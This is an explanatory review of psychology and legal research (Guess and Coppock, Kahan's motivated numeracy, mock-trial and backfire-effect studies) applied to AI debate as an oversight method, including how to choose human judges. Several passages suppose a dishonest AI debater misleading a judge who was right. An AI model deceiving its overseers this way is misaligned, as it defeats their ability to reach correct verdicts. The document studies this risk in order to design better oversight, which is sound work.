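Guess and Coppock's definition starts from the three answers one person might give to the same question after reading evidence for a policy, evidence against it, or no evidence.

effect of evidence for = answer after evidence for − answer after no evidence

effect of evidence against = answer after evidence against − answer after no evidence

If higher numbers mean more support, a person shows backlash when the first effect is negative or the second is positive.

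Nobody can observe these effects in an individual, because each person sees only one version of the evidence. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their average answers estimates the average effect. Guess and Coppock estimated this effect separately for supporters and opponents of each policy, because most theories of backlash predict that evidence will move people in the opposite direction when it contradicts their view.

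If the average shift is away from the evidence, and chance is an unlikely explanation, at least some people must have moved away from it. Some people may also have moved away when the average shift is towards the evidence. If nine people move half a point towards it and one moves a point away, the average is still 0.35 points towards it. Guess and Coppock therefore also compared how widely answers varied in each group, since backlash should spread them out. But answers also spread out when everyone moves towards the evidence by different amounts.

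### Three experiments and 24 estimates

The gun control experiment took place about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, with a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article that compared the strictness of states' gun laws with their rates of gun deaths and assaults. One version showed lower rates in stricter states, and the other showed higher rates. A control group saw neither version.

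The graphs barely affected views on specific policies, such as a ban on assault weapons. They had more effect on answers to the general question of whether gun laws should be stricter. Among people who had said yes in the first survey, 93% of the control group said yes again, compared with 85% of those who saw evidence that strict laws don't help. The clearest change was therefore among people whose view the evidence contradicted.

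In an experiment on the minimum wage, 1,169 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched two videos. The video blogger John Green and the former labor secretary Robert Reich argued for a higher minimum wage, and an actor and an economics professor argued against it. Some people watched two videos from the same side, others watched one from each side, and a placebo group watched videos about routine requirements of state wage laws.

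The capital punishment experiment adapted the 1979 materials for 686 people, nearly all of whom had firm and consistent views. Each person read two reports, each of which found that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that the data show no clear pattern.

The table gives the estimates for all three experiments, adjusted for participants' characteristics. Estimates in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. The wage figures are for two videos from the same side compared with one from each side, and the death penalty figures are per report.

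| Question | Evidence for: opponents | Evidence for: supporters | Evidence against: opponents | Evidence against: supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun policy index | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.003 | 0.04 |
| Share backing stricter gun laws | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 | **−0.07** |
| Preferred minimum wage ($) | 0.60 | **1.40** | **−0.70** | **−1.70** |
| Support for raising it (1 to 7) | **0.77** | **0.35** | −0.13 | **−0.48** |
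| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.04 | **−0.33** |
| Belief that it reduces crime (1 to 7) | **0.31** | 0.12 | **−0.20** | **−0.36** |

Of the 24 estimates, 23 are in the direction of the evidence and 11 are statistically significant. The one in the opposite direction, 0.04 in the first row, is for gun control supporters who saw evidence against it, and is too small to distinguish from zero. In follow-up surveys at least ten days later, the effects of the wage videos and the death penalty reports were smaller but still present.

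These figures include later corrections. Guess and Coppock published a corrigendum after a coding error produced the wrong standard deviations for the gun control groups. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* lists eight more mistakes, none of which changes a conclusion. They include participant counts of 1,170 and 683 instead of the 1,169 and 686 in the data, and a table that repeated another table's numbers.

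Guess and Coppock also looked for backlash within smaller groups, such as people with extreme attitudes and members of each party. They found a hint of it only among people who considered gun control unimportant. In that group, those who saw evidence against gun control gave answers slightly more favourable to it. The result was significant only at the 10% level, and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of groups examined. The theory also predicts backlash among people who care most about an issue, not among those who consider it unimportant.

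### Belief about a fact moved more than support for a policy

The last two rows of the table distinguish support for the death penalty from the belief that it reduces crime. Supporters who read two reports in favour of deterrence ended about 0.7 points more supportive on the seven-point scale than supporters who read two reports against it. Among opponents, the difference was only about 0.2 points. But the difference in belief was about one point in both groups.

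This makes sense if many opponents object to executions for moral reasons, because they can accept that the death penalty deters some murders and still want to abolish it. An experimenter who measured only their support for the policy might conclude that they had ignored the evidence, even though they had accepted it about as readily as supporters did. A debate judge usually has to say which of two answers is correct, which is closer to judging whether the death penalty deters murder than to deciding whether to support it.

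A one-point shift doesn't necessarily change a verdict, though. In the unadjusted analysis, opponents who read two reports in favour of deterrence averaged about 3.2 on the belief scale afterward, and supporters who read two reports against it averaged about 4.4. The midpoint is 4, so on average each group stayed on its original side even after seeing only opposing evidence.

The experiment can't show that people moved towards the truth either, because the researchers invented the reports. People moved towards whichever conclusion they received. In a debate, the same openness would help an honest debater correct a mistaken judge, but it would also help a dishonest one mislead a judge who was right.

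### People who saw one item from each side

In two of the experiments, some people received one item from each side, which is the closest these studies come to a debate. If mixed evidence polarizes people, supporters and opponents should have moved in opposite directions.

In the minimum wage experiment, people who watched one video from each side wanted a minimum of about $9.60 on average, compared with about $9.20 in the placebo group. After adjustment, watching both sides raised the preferred wage by 60 cents among opponents of an increase and by 49 cents among supporters. On the seven-point question about raising the wage, people who saw both sides were slightly less favourable than the placebo group, but the adjusted difference was not significant for supporters, opponents or people in between. The dollar amounts may have risen because the videos mentioned specific wages, which can pull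 people's answers towards them.

One result could indicate polarization. Answers to both questions varied more among people who watched Reich and the economics professor than in the placebo group. Some of these viewers may have moved away from the arguments they disliked, or they may all have moved in the intended direction by different amounts.

In the capital punishment experiment, 118 people read one report from each side in an exact repeat of the 1979 study, and their answers were similar to those of the original participants. On the scale from −8 to 8, supporters said they had moved 2.6 points towards the death penalty and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. Opponents also reported moving 3.5 points away from the belief that it deters crime.

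This time, a comparison group read two inconclusive reports. Opponents who read the mixed reports ended up about 0.3 points *more* convinced than the comparison group that the death penalty reduces crime. The estimate for supporters was almost the same, though not statistically significant. Support for the death penalty itself hardly differed between the groups. So the people who reported becoming more opposed showed no sign of it when Guess and Coppock compared their final answers with those of similar people.

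Readers who saw both items may have shown little net change because the items were about equally strong and cancelled out, or because the readers ignored both. Random assignment made the people who saw only one side similar to those who saw both. Those who saw one side changed their views, so cancellation is the better explanation.

Debate also needs one side to have the better case and the judge to notice. Suppose a judge starts out giving the true answer a one-in-three chance. The honest debater's case favours the true answer 6 to 1, and the dishonest debater's case favours the false answer 2 to 1. Together they favour the true answer 3 to 1, so a judge who recognizes this ends at 60% and rules correctly. A judge who is just as open-minded but thinks the two cases are equally strong stays at one in three and rules incorrectly. Guess and Coppock didn't set out to make one side's case better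 than the other's, so their experiments don't measure how often people would notice the better case.

### How people can dislike evidence and still be moved by it

The people who read mixed reports on the death penalty also rated them with the same bias as participants in 1979. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the report in favour of deterrence 4.1 points more convincing than the one against it. Opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing than the one against, giving it −1.5 on average. Yet across the whole experiment, each report in favour of deterrence raised opponents' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points.

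These results are compatible because a low rating can reduce how far someone moves without reversing the direction. Suppose an opponent gives deterrence a 20% chance and considers a report worth only 1.5 to 1. The opponent's belief should still rise to 27%. A supporter who starts at 80% and considers the same report worth 4 to 1 should end at 94%. Both move towards the report's conclusion, although they disagree about its quality. In the earlier formula, the opponent's k is low but above zero.

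Experiments that record only how people rate arguments can make judges look more stubborn than they are. A debate experiment that asks only who argued better may detect bias in how judges rate arguments but miss changes in what they believe.

### Corrections of false political claims

Much of the worry about backlash comes from studies of fact-checking. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes five experiments he ran with Jason Reifler in 2005 and 2006. Undergraduates read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the people most inclined to accept it. One of those claims was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion.

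Journalists and researchers often cited the study as evidence that corrections generally backfire, although the other three experiments found no such effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants and found that none backfired. Corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018). According to Poynter (2016), an early version of Wood and Porter's study covered 36 topics and found one backfire, which again concerned Iraq's weapons.

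Some apparent backfires may come from poor measurement. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, compared many corrected claims and measured how consistently people answered the same question on two occasions. They found more apparent backfire on questions that people answered less consistently. When people's answers fluctuate anyway, some will seem to move away from a correction by chance. The same could happen in a debate experiment, so a few judges moving away from the side an argument supports would be weak evidence of backfire.

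Nyhan now considers backfire effects "extremely rare in practice" and thinks false beliefs persist because corrections often wear off and people keep hearing the false claim from politicians they trust. After Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. Fading matters less in debate, because the judge gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end.

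Studies of corrections are in one way a better guide to debate than studies of evidence about policy, because the researchers know the right answer. People persuaded by a correction become more accurate. But a correction in a news article usually goes unanswered, while in a debate the other side attacks it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li suggest that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction. If so, debate could weaken the correction's effect, because the dishonest debater supplies the counterarguments.

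### Counterarguments aimed at what people care about most

Defenders of the backlash theory could still object that researchers had chosen the issues. The theory predicts backlash only when someone has a strong attitude to protect, and a participant may care little about a topic that dominates the news. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, therefore asked each participant to describe a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The language model GPT-3 turned each answer into a statement the participant could agree or disagree with, then wrote arguments about it. Participants named 66 topics, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

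| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,782 | Four short arguments: all agreeing, all opposing, or two of each | No polarization |
| 2 | 1,137 | The same, a week after the first survey | No polarization, slightly lower certainty |
| 3 | 2,000 | A passionate but civil rebuttal, or an unrelated text | Attitudes weakened by 0.51 points out of 7 |
| 4 | 2,017 | A hostile rebuttal, or an unrelated text | Attitudes hardened on two new scales |
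| 5 | 1,922 | A civil rebuttal, a hostile one, or an unrelated text | Civil: softened on one scale. Hostile: hardened on the other |

*The count for experiment 3 is the number recruited, before exclusions. The count for experiment 2 covers people with usable arguments on their chosen issue.*

In the first two experiments, Velez and Liu also varied the instructions. They told some participants to set their feelings aside and consider whether each argument was true, and others to think about what each argument meant to them given their existing beliefs, without worrying about accuracy. Even the second instruction didn't produce polarization. In the first experiment, people given that instruction who read two arguments from each side became slightly less certain than those who read only agreeing arguments, by about 0.9 points out of 100.

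The participants resisted the opposing arguments, as the theory predicts, but their attitudes didn't harden. In the first experiment, 25% of people's comments on opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% of their comments on agreeing ones. In the second, people rated arguments for their own side as stronger, and this bias was larger on the issue they had chosen than on one they cared less about.

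The third experiment also conflicts with Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable people polarize most. Knowledgeable participants softened their views more than the others did after the civil rebuttal. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of a subject makes judges harder to persuade.

Velez and Liu then made the arguments hostile by telling the model to write an emotionally charged reply that "directly attacks what the person said". A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. In the first experiment, 71% of participants had reported the highest possible certainty before reading anything, so the scale could not register any increase for them. The new scales instead measured how willing people were to defend their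 position in public, for example in an interview, and to make sacrifices for it.

In the fourth experiment, the hostile rebuttal raised willingness to defend the position by 0.19 points and willingness to bear costs by 0.18. The fifth experiment replicated only the effect on willingness to bear costs, which rose by 0.20 points. The civil rebuttal lowered willingness to defend the position by 0.22 points.

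Velez and Liu conclude that vitriol causes polarization and ordinary disagreement does not, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than their conclusion implies. The civil rebuttal also raised willingness to make sacrifices, by a non-significant 0.09 points, which is not much less than the vitriolic rebuttal's 0.20 given the uncertainty in both estimates. The new scales also measure commitment more than belief. Someone who has just been insulted may want to fight harder for their position without thinking it more likely to be correct. Velez calls the result an "interesting corner case" in New Instruments' *The Fairest Test*, and no direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

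If hostility does harden attitudes, the problem should be manageable in debate. Developers can filter abuse from a transcript much more easily than they can change what a judge believes. A debater who insults a judge's existing view would also tend to lose, so training on verdicts should discourage such insults.

*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), the nearest follow-up, uses the same tailored method to investigate why corrections change beliefs more than attitudes. Participants described a deeply held attitude and the factual belief most central to it. They then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or an unrelated text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they addressed, and the effects were still present a week later. The argument against the central belief changed attitudes more and for longer.

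This could explain the gap between belief and attitude in the capital punishment experiment, if deterrence was not the main reason most opponents objected to executions. A debate judge's answer may similarly depend on one particular belief. A debater who can identify that belief, perhaps from the judge's questions, should be more likely to change the verdict.

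## Whether better reasoners are less bound by prior belief

People who reason well seem an obvious choice for developers selecting debate judges, but they might also be better at defending what they already believe. Taber and Lodge's results for political knowledge suggested this, but Velez and Liu's did not. In the best-known experiment on reasoning ability, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. When the table was about gun control, the people best with numbers were the most divided along party lines.

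### A table that misleads at first glance

In one version, participants read about a trial of a new skin cream. Some patients with rashes used the cream and others didn't, and a table showed how many in each group got better or worse over two weeks. Participants had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than those who didn't. The table below uses smaller numbers than the original and adds a last column that participants didn't see.

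| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Most people compare only two of the numbers. Some notice that 12 cream users got better while only 4 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. This ignores the patients who got better without it. Others compare the 12 with the 5 who got better without the cream, which ignores how many more patients used it. The right comparison is between the proportions of each group that got better. That proportion was lower among cream users, so the table is evidence against the cream.

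Kahan and colleagues used larger numbers in nearly the same proportions (223 and 75 in the top row, 107 and 21 in the bottom), chosen so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Swapping the column headings reversed the correct answer without changing the arithmetic. They used the same numbers for a study of cities, some of which had banned carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, and in the other, more likely to rise. Each participant saw one of the four tables. Overall, 59% answered incorrectly, which is worse than guessing.

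The participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Three of the questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The CRT is meant to measure whether people check a tempting answer before giving it, and interpreting the table correctly requires the same habit.

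### More numerate and more divided

When the question was about skin cream, numerate people did better whatever their politics. Among those in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% answered correctly, but only 57% did when the question was about gun control.

The next table compares people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three right. It gives Kahan and colleagues' estimates of how much more often the higher-scoring group read the gun control data correctly.

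| Participant | What the data showed about the ban | Advantage of the numerate group (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | Less crime | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | More crime | 21 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat | More crime | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican | Less crime | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped only when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. Among the less numerate, people whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than people whose side it contradicted. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points. That is 20 points wider, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could be as small as about 4 points or as large as about 36.

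Kahan and colleagues attribute this to identity-protective cognition, the idea that people interpret evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. One person's opinion of gun bans has almost no effect on the law, but they could lose friends for holding the wrong one. A numerate person would therefore accept the shortcut when it gives the answer their side prefers, and do the harder calculation when it doesn't.

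The division grew because numerate people did better on welcome results. They did no worse than anyone else on unwelcome results, so even if the finding is correct, it gives no reason to prefer judges who are bad with numbers.

### Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect

Ballarini and Sloman (2017) repeated the experiment and found that politics affected people's answers, but did not find that it affected numerate people more. Kahan and Peters replied in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated* that this study had too few participants to detect the effect. They also reported a successful replication of their own and argued that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans.

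Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to answer that objection. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that samples US households at random, consulted one of the original authors about whether it was representative enough, and published their analysis plan in advance. Each participant saw a table with the original numbers about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

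Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. But numeracy helped almost equally whether the result was welcome or unwelcome (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the original topic, political fit made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, although the contrast between the halves was not statistically significant.

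In 2021, Persson and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political division, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024). Stagnaro and colleagues class that study and two others as mixed, and list six more that failed to find the effect and one, in Australia, that found it.

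Yu and Opfer's own experiment used the skin cream and gun control tables with 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. They also drew the same data as number lines, which show each proportion as a length.

| Study | Participants | Topics | Were numerate people more divided by politics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control, skin cream | Yes |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun control, skin cream | Not in general |
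| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five political topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control, skin cream | No |

The number lines raised accuracy from 43% to 56% and helped about as much on gun control as on skin cream. This is mildly encouraging for debate because an honest debater can present evidence in a form that is harder to misread.

Even the basic political bias doesn't appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) tested 1,114 participants with similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

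### Party loyalty or different beliefs

The original experiment also has a problem that a larger sample can't fix. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that such experiments often don't separate political identity from prior factual beliefs. Kahan and colleagues could randomly assign the tables but not people's parties, and Democrats and Republicans differ in what they have read and heard about guns as well as in their loyalties.

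Suppose someone believes that gun bans reduce crime, but at first glance the table seems to show the opposite. They might suspect that they have misread it and check. A numerate person who checks will probably find the correct answer, while a less numerate person may not. Someone whose first glance matches what they expected has no reason to check. This would produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found, even if nobody cared about protecting their identity.

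One of Kahan and colleagues' own results fits this account. They estimated that a person with average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that a gun ban increased crime than when the data showed that it reduced crime. They hadn't predicted this effect, which has no obvious party motive, and suggested that many people of all political views already expected a gun ban to be ineffective.

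Yu and Opfer looked for the same effect by asking participants beforehand what they thought the ban or the cream would do. In an unplanned analysis, numeracy helped more when the data agreed with the person's prior attitude, for both gun control and skin cream. Political parties have no position on skin cream, so party loyalty can't explain the skin cream result. But on both topics, numerate people were more accurate than others when the correct answer was "increase" and less accurate when it was "decrease". Neither theory predicts this, so it would be unwise to rely much on the finding about prior attitudes.

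Prior beliefs probably don't fully explain the advantage of a politically welcome result. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for them, that advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and agreement with a prior belief added a further 6. Some of the remaining 8.1 points could still reflect beliefs that their questions didn't measure, but the finding suggests that identity plays some role.

The two explanations have different implications for debate. If a judge went wrong because nothing prompted them to check, the opposing debater can prompt them by pointing out that the two groups differ in size. But a judge who wants their party's answer to be true may look for a reason to reject the correction. Ballarini and Sloman's experiment comes closest to testing this, because it made some participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Highly numerate people were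 biased when they had to produce an answer themselves, but not when they evaluated reasons for competing answers. This finding would be encouraging for debate if it held up, but Kahan and Peters's complaint about the sample size applies to it too.

### The case that analytic thinkers are more accurate

Pennycook and Rand (2022) are more optimistic. In *Why Do People Fall for Fake News*, they argue that reasoning usually leads people towards accurate beliefs, even on political topics. In their earlier study *Lazy, not biased*, people with higher CRT scores were better at telling false headlines from true ones, including headlines that suited their politics. Pennycook told PsyPost that people who fell for fake news were "just being lazy cognitively".

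Stagnaro and colleagues' results support this view, since numerate people were more accurate whichever side the data favoured. Rand is an author of both studies, but two separate teams, Persson's and that of Yu and Opfer, also did not find that numeracy generally increased political division.

The headline study is weaker evidence about debate. False headlines are often implausible to anyone who knows a little about the world, so a careful reader can reject them using what they already believe. Debate is harder when the judge's existing belief is false, because checking an argument against that belief would lead the judge away from the truth.

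*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) illustrates the difference between being accurate and being unbiased. Participants evaluated two fictitious studies about climate change. Numerate people were better at telling the two studies' outcomes apart, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether numeracy weakened people's tendency to favour their own attitude. Enjoying effortful thought didn't weaken that tendency.

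### What this means for choosing judges

A developer might want judges who are accurate overall, or judges who are equally accurate whether the truth confirms or contradicts their beliefs. Numeracy seems to help with the first goal. Suppose one judge reads 50% of tables correctly when the result suits their politics and 41% when it doesn't. If numeracy helps equally in both cases, a more numerate judge might score 61% and 52%. The more numerate judge is the better choice, but is still nine points less accurate when the result doesn't suit their politics.

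Neither numeracy nor a score on a reflection test has been shown to identify people who set their prior beliefs aside. This conclusion is fairly strong for numeracy when the evidence is a table of political data, because the large study by Stagnaro and colleagues found almost no relationship between numeracy and the size of the political bias. It is weaker for the CRT, since most of these experiments used its questions only as part of a numeracy test. Kahan and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which people with high CRT scores credited evidence more selectively, but that evidence was not numerical, and the study has the same difficulty separating identity from belief.

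This conclusion is least certain for debate because, apart from Ballarini and Sloman's participants, people in these experiments interpreted data without anyone arguing for the other reading. Good reasoners might gain more than others from hearing an error explained, and that could matter more than how well they find errors on their own.

Developers could measure how much candidates' prior beliefs affect their judgments instead of relying on these tests. They could ask candidates for their beliefs, give them practice debates with known answers, and compare their accuracy when the correct answer contradicts those beliefs with their accuracy when it agrees. Each candidate would need to judge many debates, because a gap of nine points is hard to distinguish from chance in a short trial. Kahan and colleagues accept that some people may have a disposition that protects them from this bias, but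 they think such people are rare and that tests of numeracy and reflection don't identify them.

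## People who rule on human disputes: mock trials and online debates

Jurors do almost the same job as debate judges. They hear two opposing cases about someone else's dispute, then return a verdict. Lawyers in adversarial systems such as the American one have long argued that having an advocate for each side keeps the decision-maker from relying on first impressions. The legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that without opposing advocates, people "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar".

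### Two advocates or one neutral presenter

Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this claim in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). Damaska describes the experiment in detail in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). College students acted as judges in an invented case about a tavern fight. The defendant had fought back against an attacker, and the students had to decide whether the law allowed that much force.

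The experimenters first gave half of the students a reason to expect guilt. These students heard about a series of other cases, in most of which the same kind of act was unlawful, according to Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of *Procedural Justice*, Thibaut and Walker's book about this research. The experimenters gave the other students no reason to expect that the defendant had acted either lawfully or unlawfully.

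All the students then heard the same 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting that the force was justified and 25 that it wasn't. In the adversary version, one person sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read the damaging statements, while another sat at a table marked "defense" and read the favourable ones. In the other version, a single person read all 50 statements, still in two groups.

For students with no expectation of guilt, the number of presenters made no significant difference. Students who expected guilt convicted more often when they heard a single presenter than when they heard two advocates. Damaska reports that this difference was statistically significant but doesn't give its size. Hearing two advocates didn't entirely remove the effect of the expectation, since Diamond and Zeisel report that expecting guilt generally led to more guilty verdicts.

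This was a demanding comparison for the adversary version because the single presenter, unlike a consultant, gave both sides in full. Some later experiments similarly showed judges AI arguments for both answers. Since the content was identical, any advantage had to come from having two people speak for the two sides.

Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges expect advocates to be biased and therefore discount what they say, but trust a presenter who seems balanced. The timing fits this explanation, since the gap was widest partway through, when students who expected guilt had heard only the damaging facts. Those who heard these facts from a prosecutor were less swayed than those who heard them from the neutral presenter, so they discounted an advocate even when the advocate was telling them what they already expected. By contrast, the readers of political news in Knobloch-Westerwick's research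 discounted slanted sources only when they disagreed with them. Perhaps people more readily distrust their own side when that side is just an expectation they picked up a few minutes earlier.

The order of the two cases also mattered, and the later one had more influence. But jurors can start leaning towards one side early on. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes research by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, whose first experiment had 126 participants. They found that early leanings biased how people viewed later evidence. A debate judge who starts with no opinion could therefore form one in the first round and let it bias how they read the rest of the transcript.

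### What the mock trial left out

Diamond and Zeisel say that Thibaut and Walker replicated their experiments in France, Germany and England, but still want replications with people other than students. They also think the laboratory versions of the two legal systems differ more than the real ones do. In European criminal courts, prosecution and defence lawyers also oppose each other, although the judge asks most of the questions.

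Damaska accepted the findings but thought they supported a much narrower conclusion than the experimenters drew. The students took all fifty statements as true and only had to decide what followed from them, which is more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. The facts were also split evenly, and an expectation may matter most when nothing else favors either side. Students in both versions listened passively, so the experiment didn't test a judge who questions witnesses.

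His most important objection for AI debate is that the case had no correct answer, so the students who resisted their expectation may have been wrong to do so. Reducing an expectation of guilt should reduce false convictions, but the total number of errors might not fall, because false acquittals could increase. In an AI debate, those extra errors would be harmful reversals.

### How advocates change the evidence

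The experimenters chose the facts in the tavern experiment, but Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) let the advocates choose them in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*. They had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case where a man called Adams stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor. The students bought facts with points they were trying to save, then decided which to pass on to the judge. Some were told to win for their client and believed that their pay partly depended on it. Others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision.

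The experimenters controlled how many of the available facts favoured each side. They then paired the students and worked out what a judge would have received from both attorneys. In the table, the first number in each split is the share of facts favouring one party, which in mixed pairs is the advocate's client.

| Pair of attorneys | Facts they found | Facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two advocates | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
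| Two advocates | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| Two neutral attorneys | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral attorneys | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One advocate, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Two opposing advocates made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Advocates reported almost no facts that hurt their client, and those with a weak case searched harder, buying about 26 facts, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys in the same position. Lind and colleagues point out that this can be useful when the facts found so far are misleading by chance. When those facts are representative, it hides how strong the better case is.

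If all facts are equally informative and a judge only compares the number on each side, a 75–25 split favors the true answer by 3 to 1 and a 64–36 split favors it by about 1.8 to 1. A judge who starts by giving the true answer a one-in-three chance would end at 60% in the first case but only 47% in the second, and so would return the wrong verdict in the second. Real judges can weigh facts as well as count them. But in an AI debate with equal word limits, both debaters can fill their space however weak their case is, so the judge can learn very little from the number of points on each side.

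Advocates can also affect the evidence before it reaches court. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* cites experiments by Sheppard and Vidmar (1980) in which witnesses watched a film of a fight and testified a week later. Witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer before testifying gave more biased testimony than those interviewed by a nonpartisan one. Playing the role seems to change the advocates too. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that it skews how they interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case. In an AI debate about a fixed text, debaters can't coach the source as they might a witness, but they can still quote it selectively.

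### Considering the opposite

Suspicion of advocates is one reason opposing cases might help a biased judge. Another is that people often don't think of the opposite case unless something prompts them to. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston tested such a prompt on people assessing evidence about social issues and people testing impressions of someone's personality. In the evidence task, they told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had found the opposite, and told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

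Asking people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also reduced bias more than asking for fairness, even without any instruction. Asking for fairness may do little because biased people generally think they are already being fair, whereas asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to check.

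Similar prompts work on other kinds of judgement. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to list reasons for and against two possible answers before choosing one and estimating the probability that it was right. This improved their calibration, and a second experiment suggested that the improvement came from the reasons against the chosen answer. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. When experts listed arguments against the number, it influenced them less.

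In a debate, the judge doesn't have to think of the opposite case, because the opponent presents it. But reading someone else's objection is different from asking whether you would have accepted an argument if it had pointed the other way. Taber and Lodge's participants read opposing arguments and spent their effort arguing against them. Experimenters could easily add the question from the 1984 study to a debate by asking it of judges before they give a verdict. A debater could also raise it during the debate, for instance by pointing out that the judge would not accept the same kind of source from the other side.

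### Knowing that one side is missing

People who know that one side of a dispute is missing could in principle correct for it without being prompted. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested this with short legal disputes in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after the manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor.

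Some participants acted as jurors, who read both sides' arguments and voted. Others read the background and only one side's argument, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. To make it as easy as possible for these one-sided readers to correct for the missing argument, the experimenters repeatedly told them that the jurors had seen both sides. The arguments also contained no facts beyond those in the background, and the missing case was easy to guess.

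The predictions still favoured the side people had read. In the first experiment, those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the averages were 12.6 and 7.7. The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive.

One-sided readers were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, they gave slightly narrower ranges than people who had read both sides (10.4 votes against 11.1 in the first experiment), even though they knew less. Brenner and colleagues think that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's story is more consistent than two conflicting ones. The evidence that one-sided readers were less accurate is weaker. In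 the first experiment, only those who had read the plaintiff's side did worse than the jurors, and in the video experiment the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A judge in a consultancy, who knows that the adviser was assigned an answer, is in much the same position. Brenner and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge won't stop the judge from trusting the adviser too much and feeling too sure. A debate judge who reads both sides should feel less certain, which would be an improvement.

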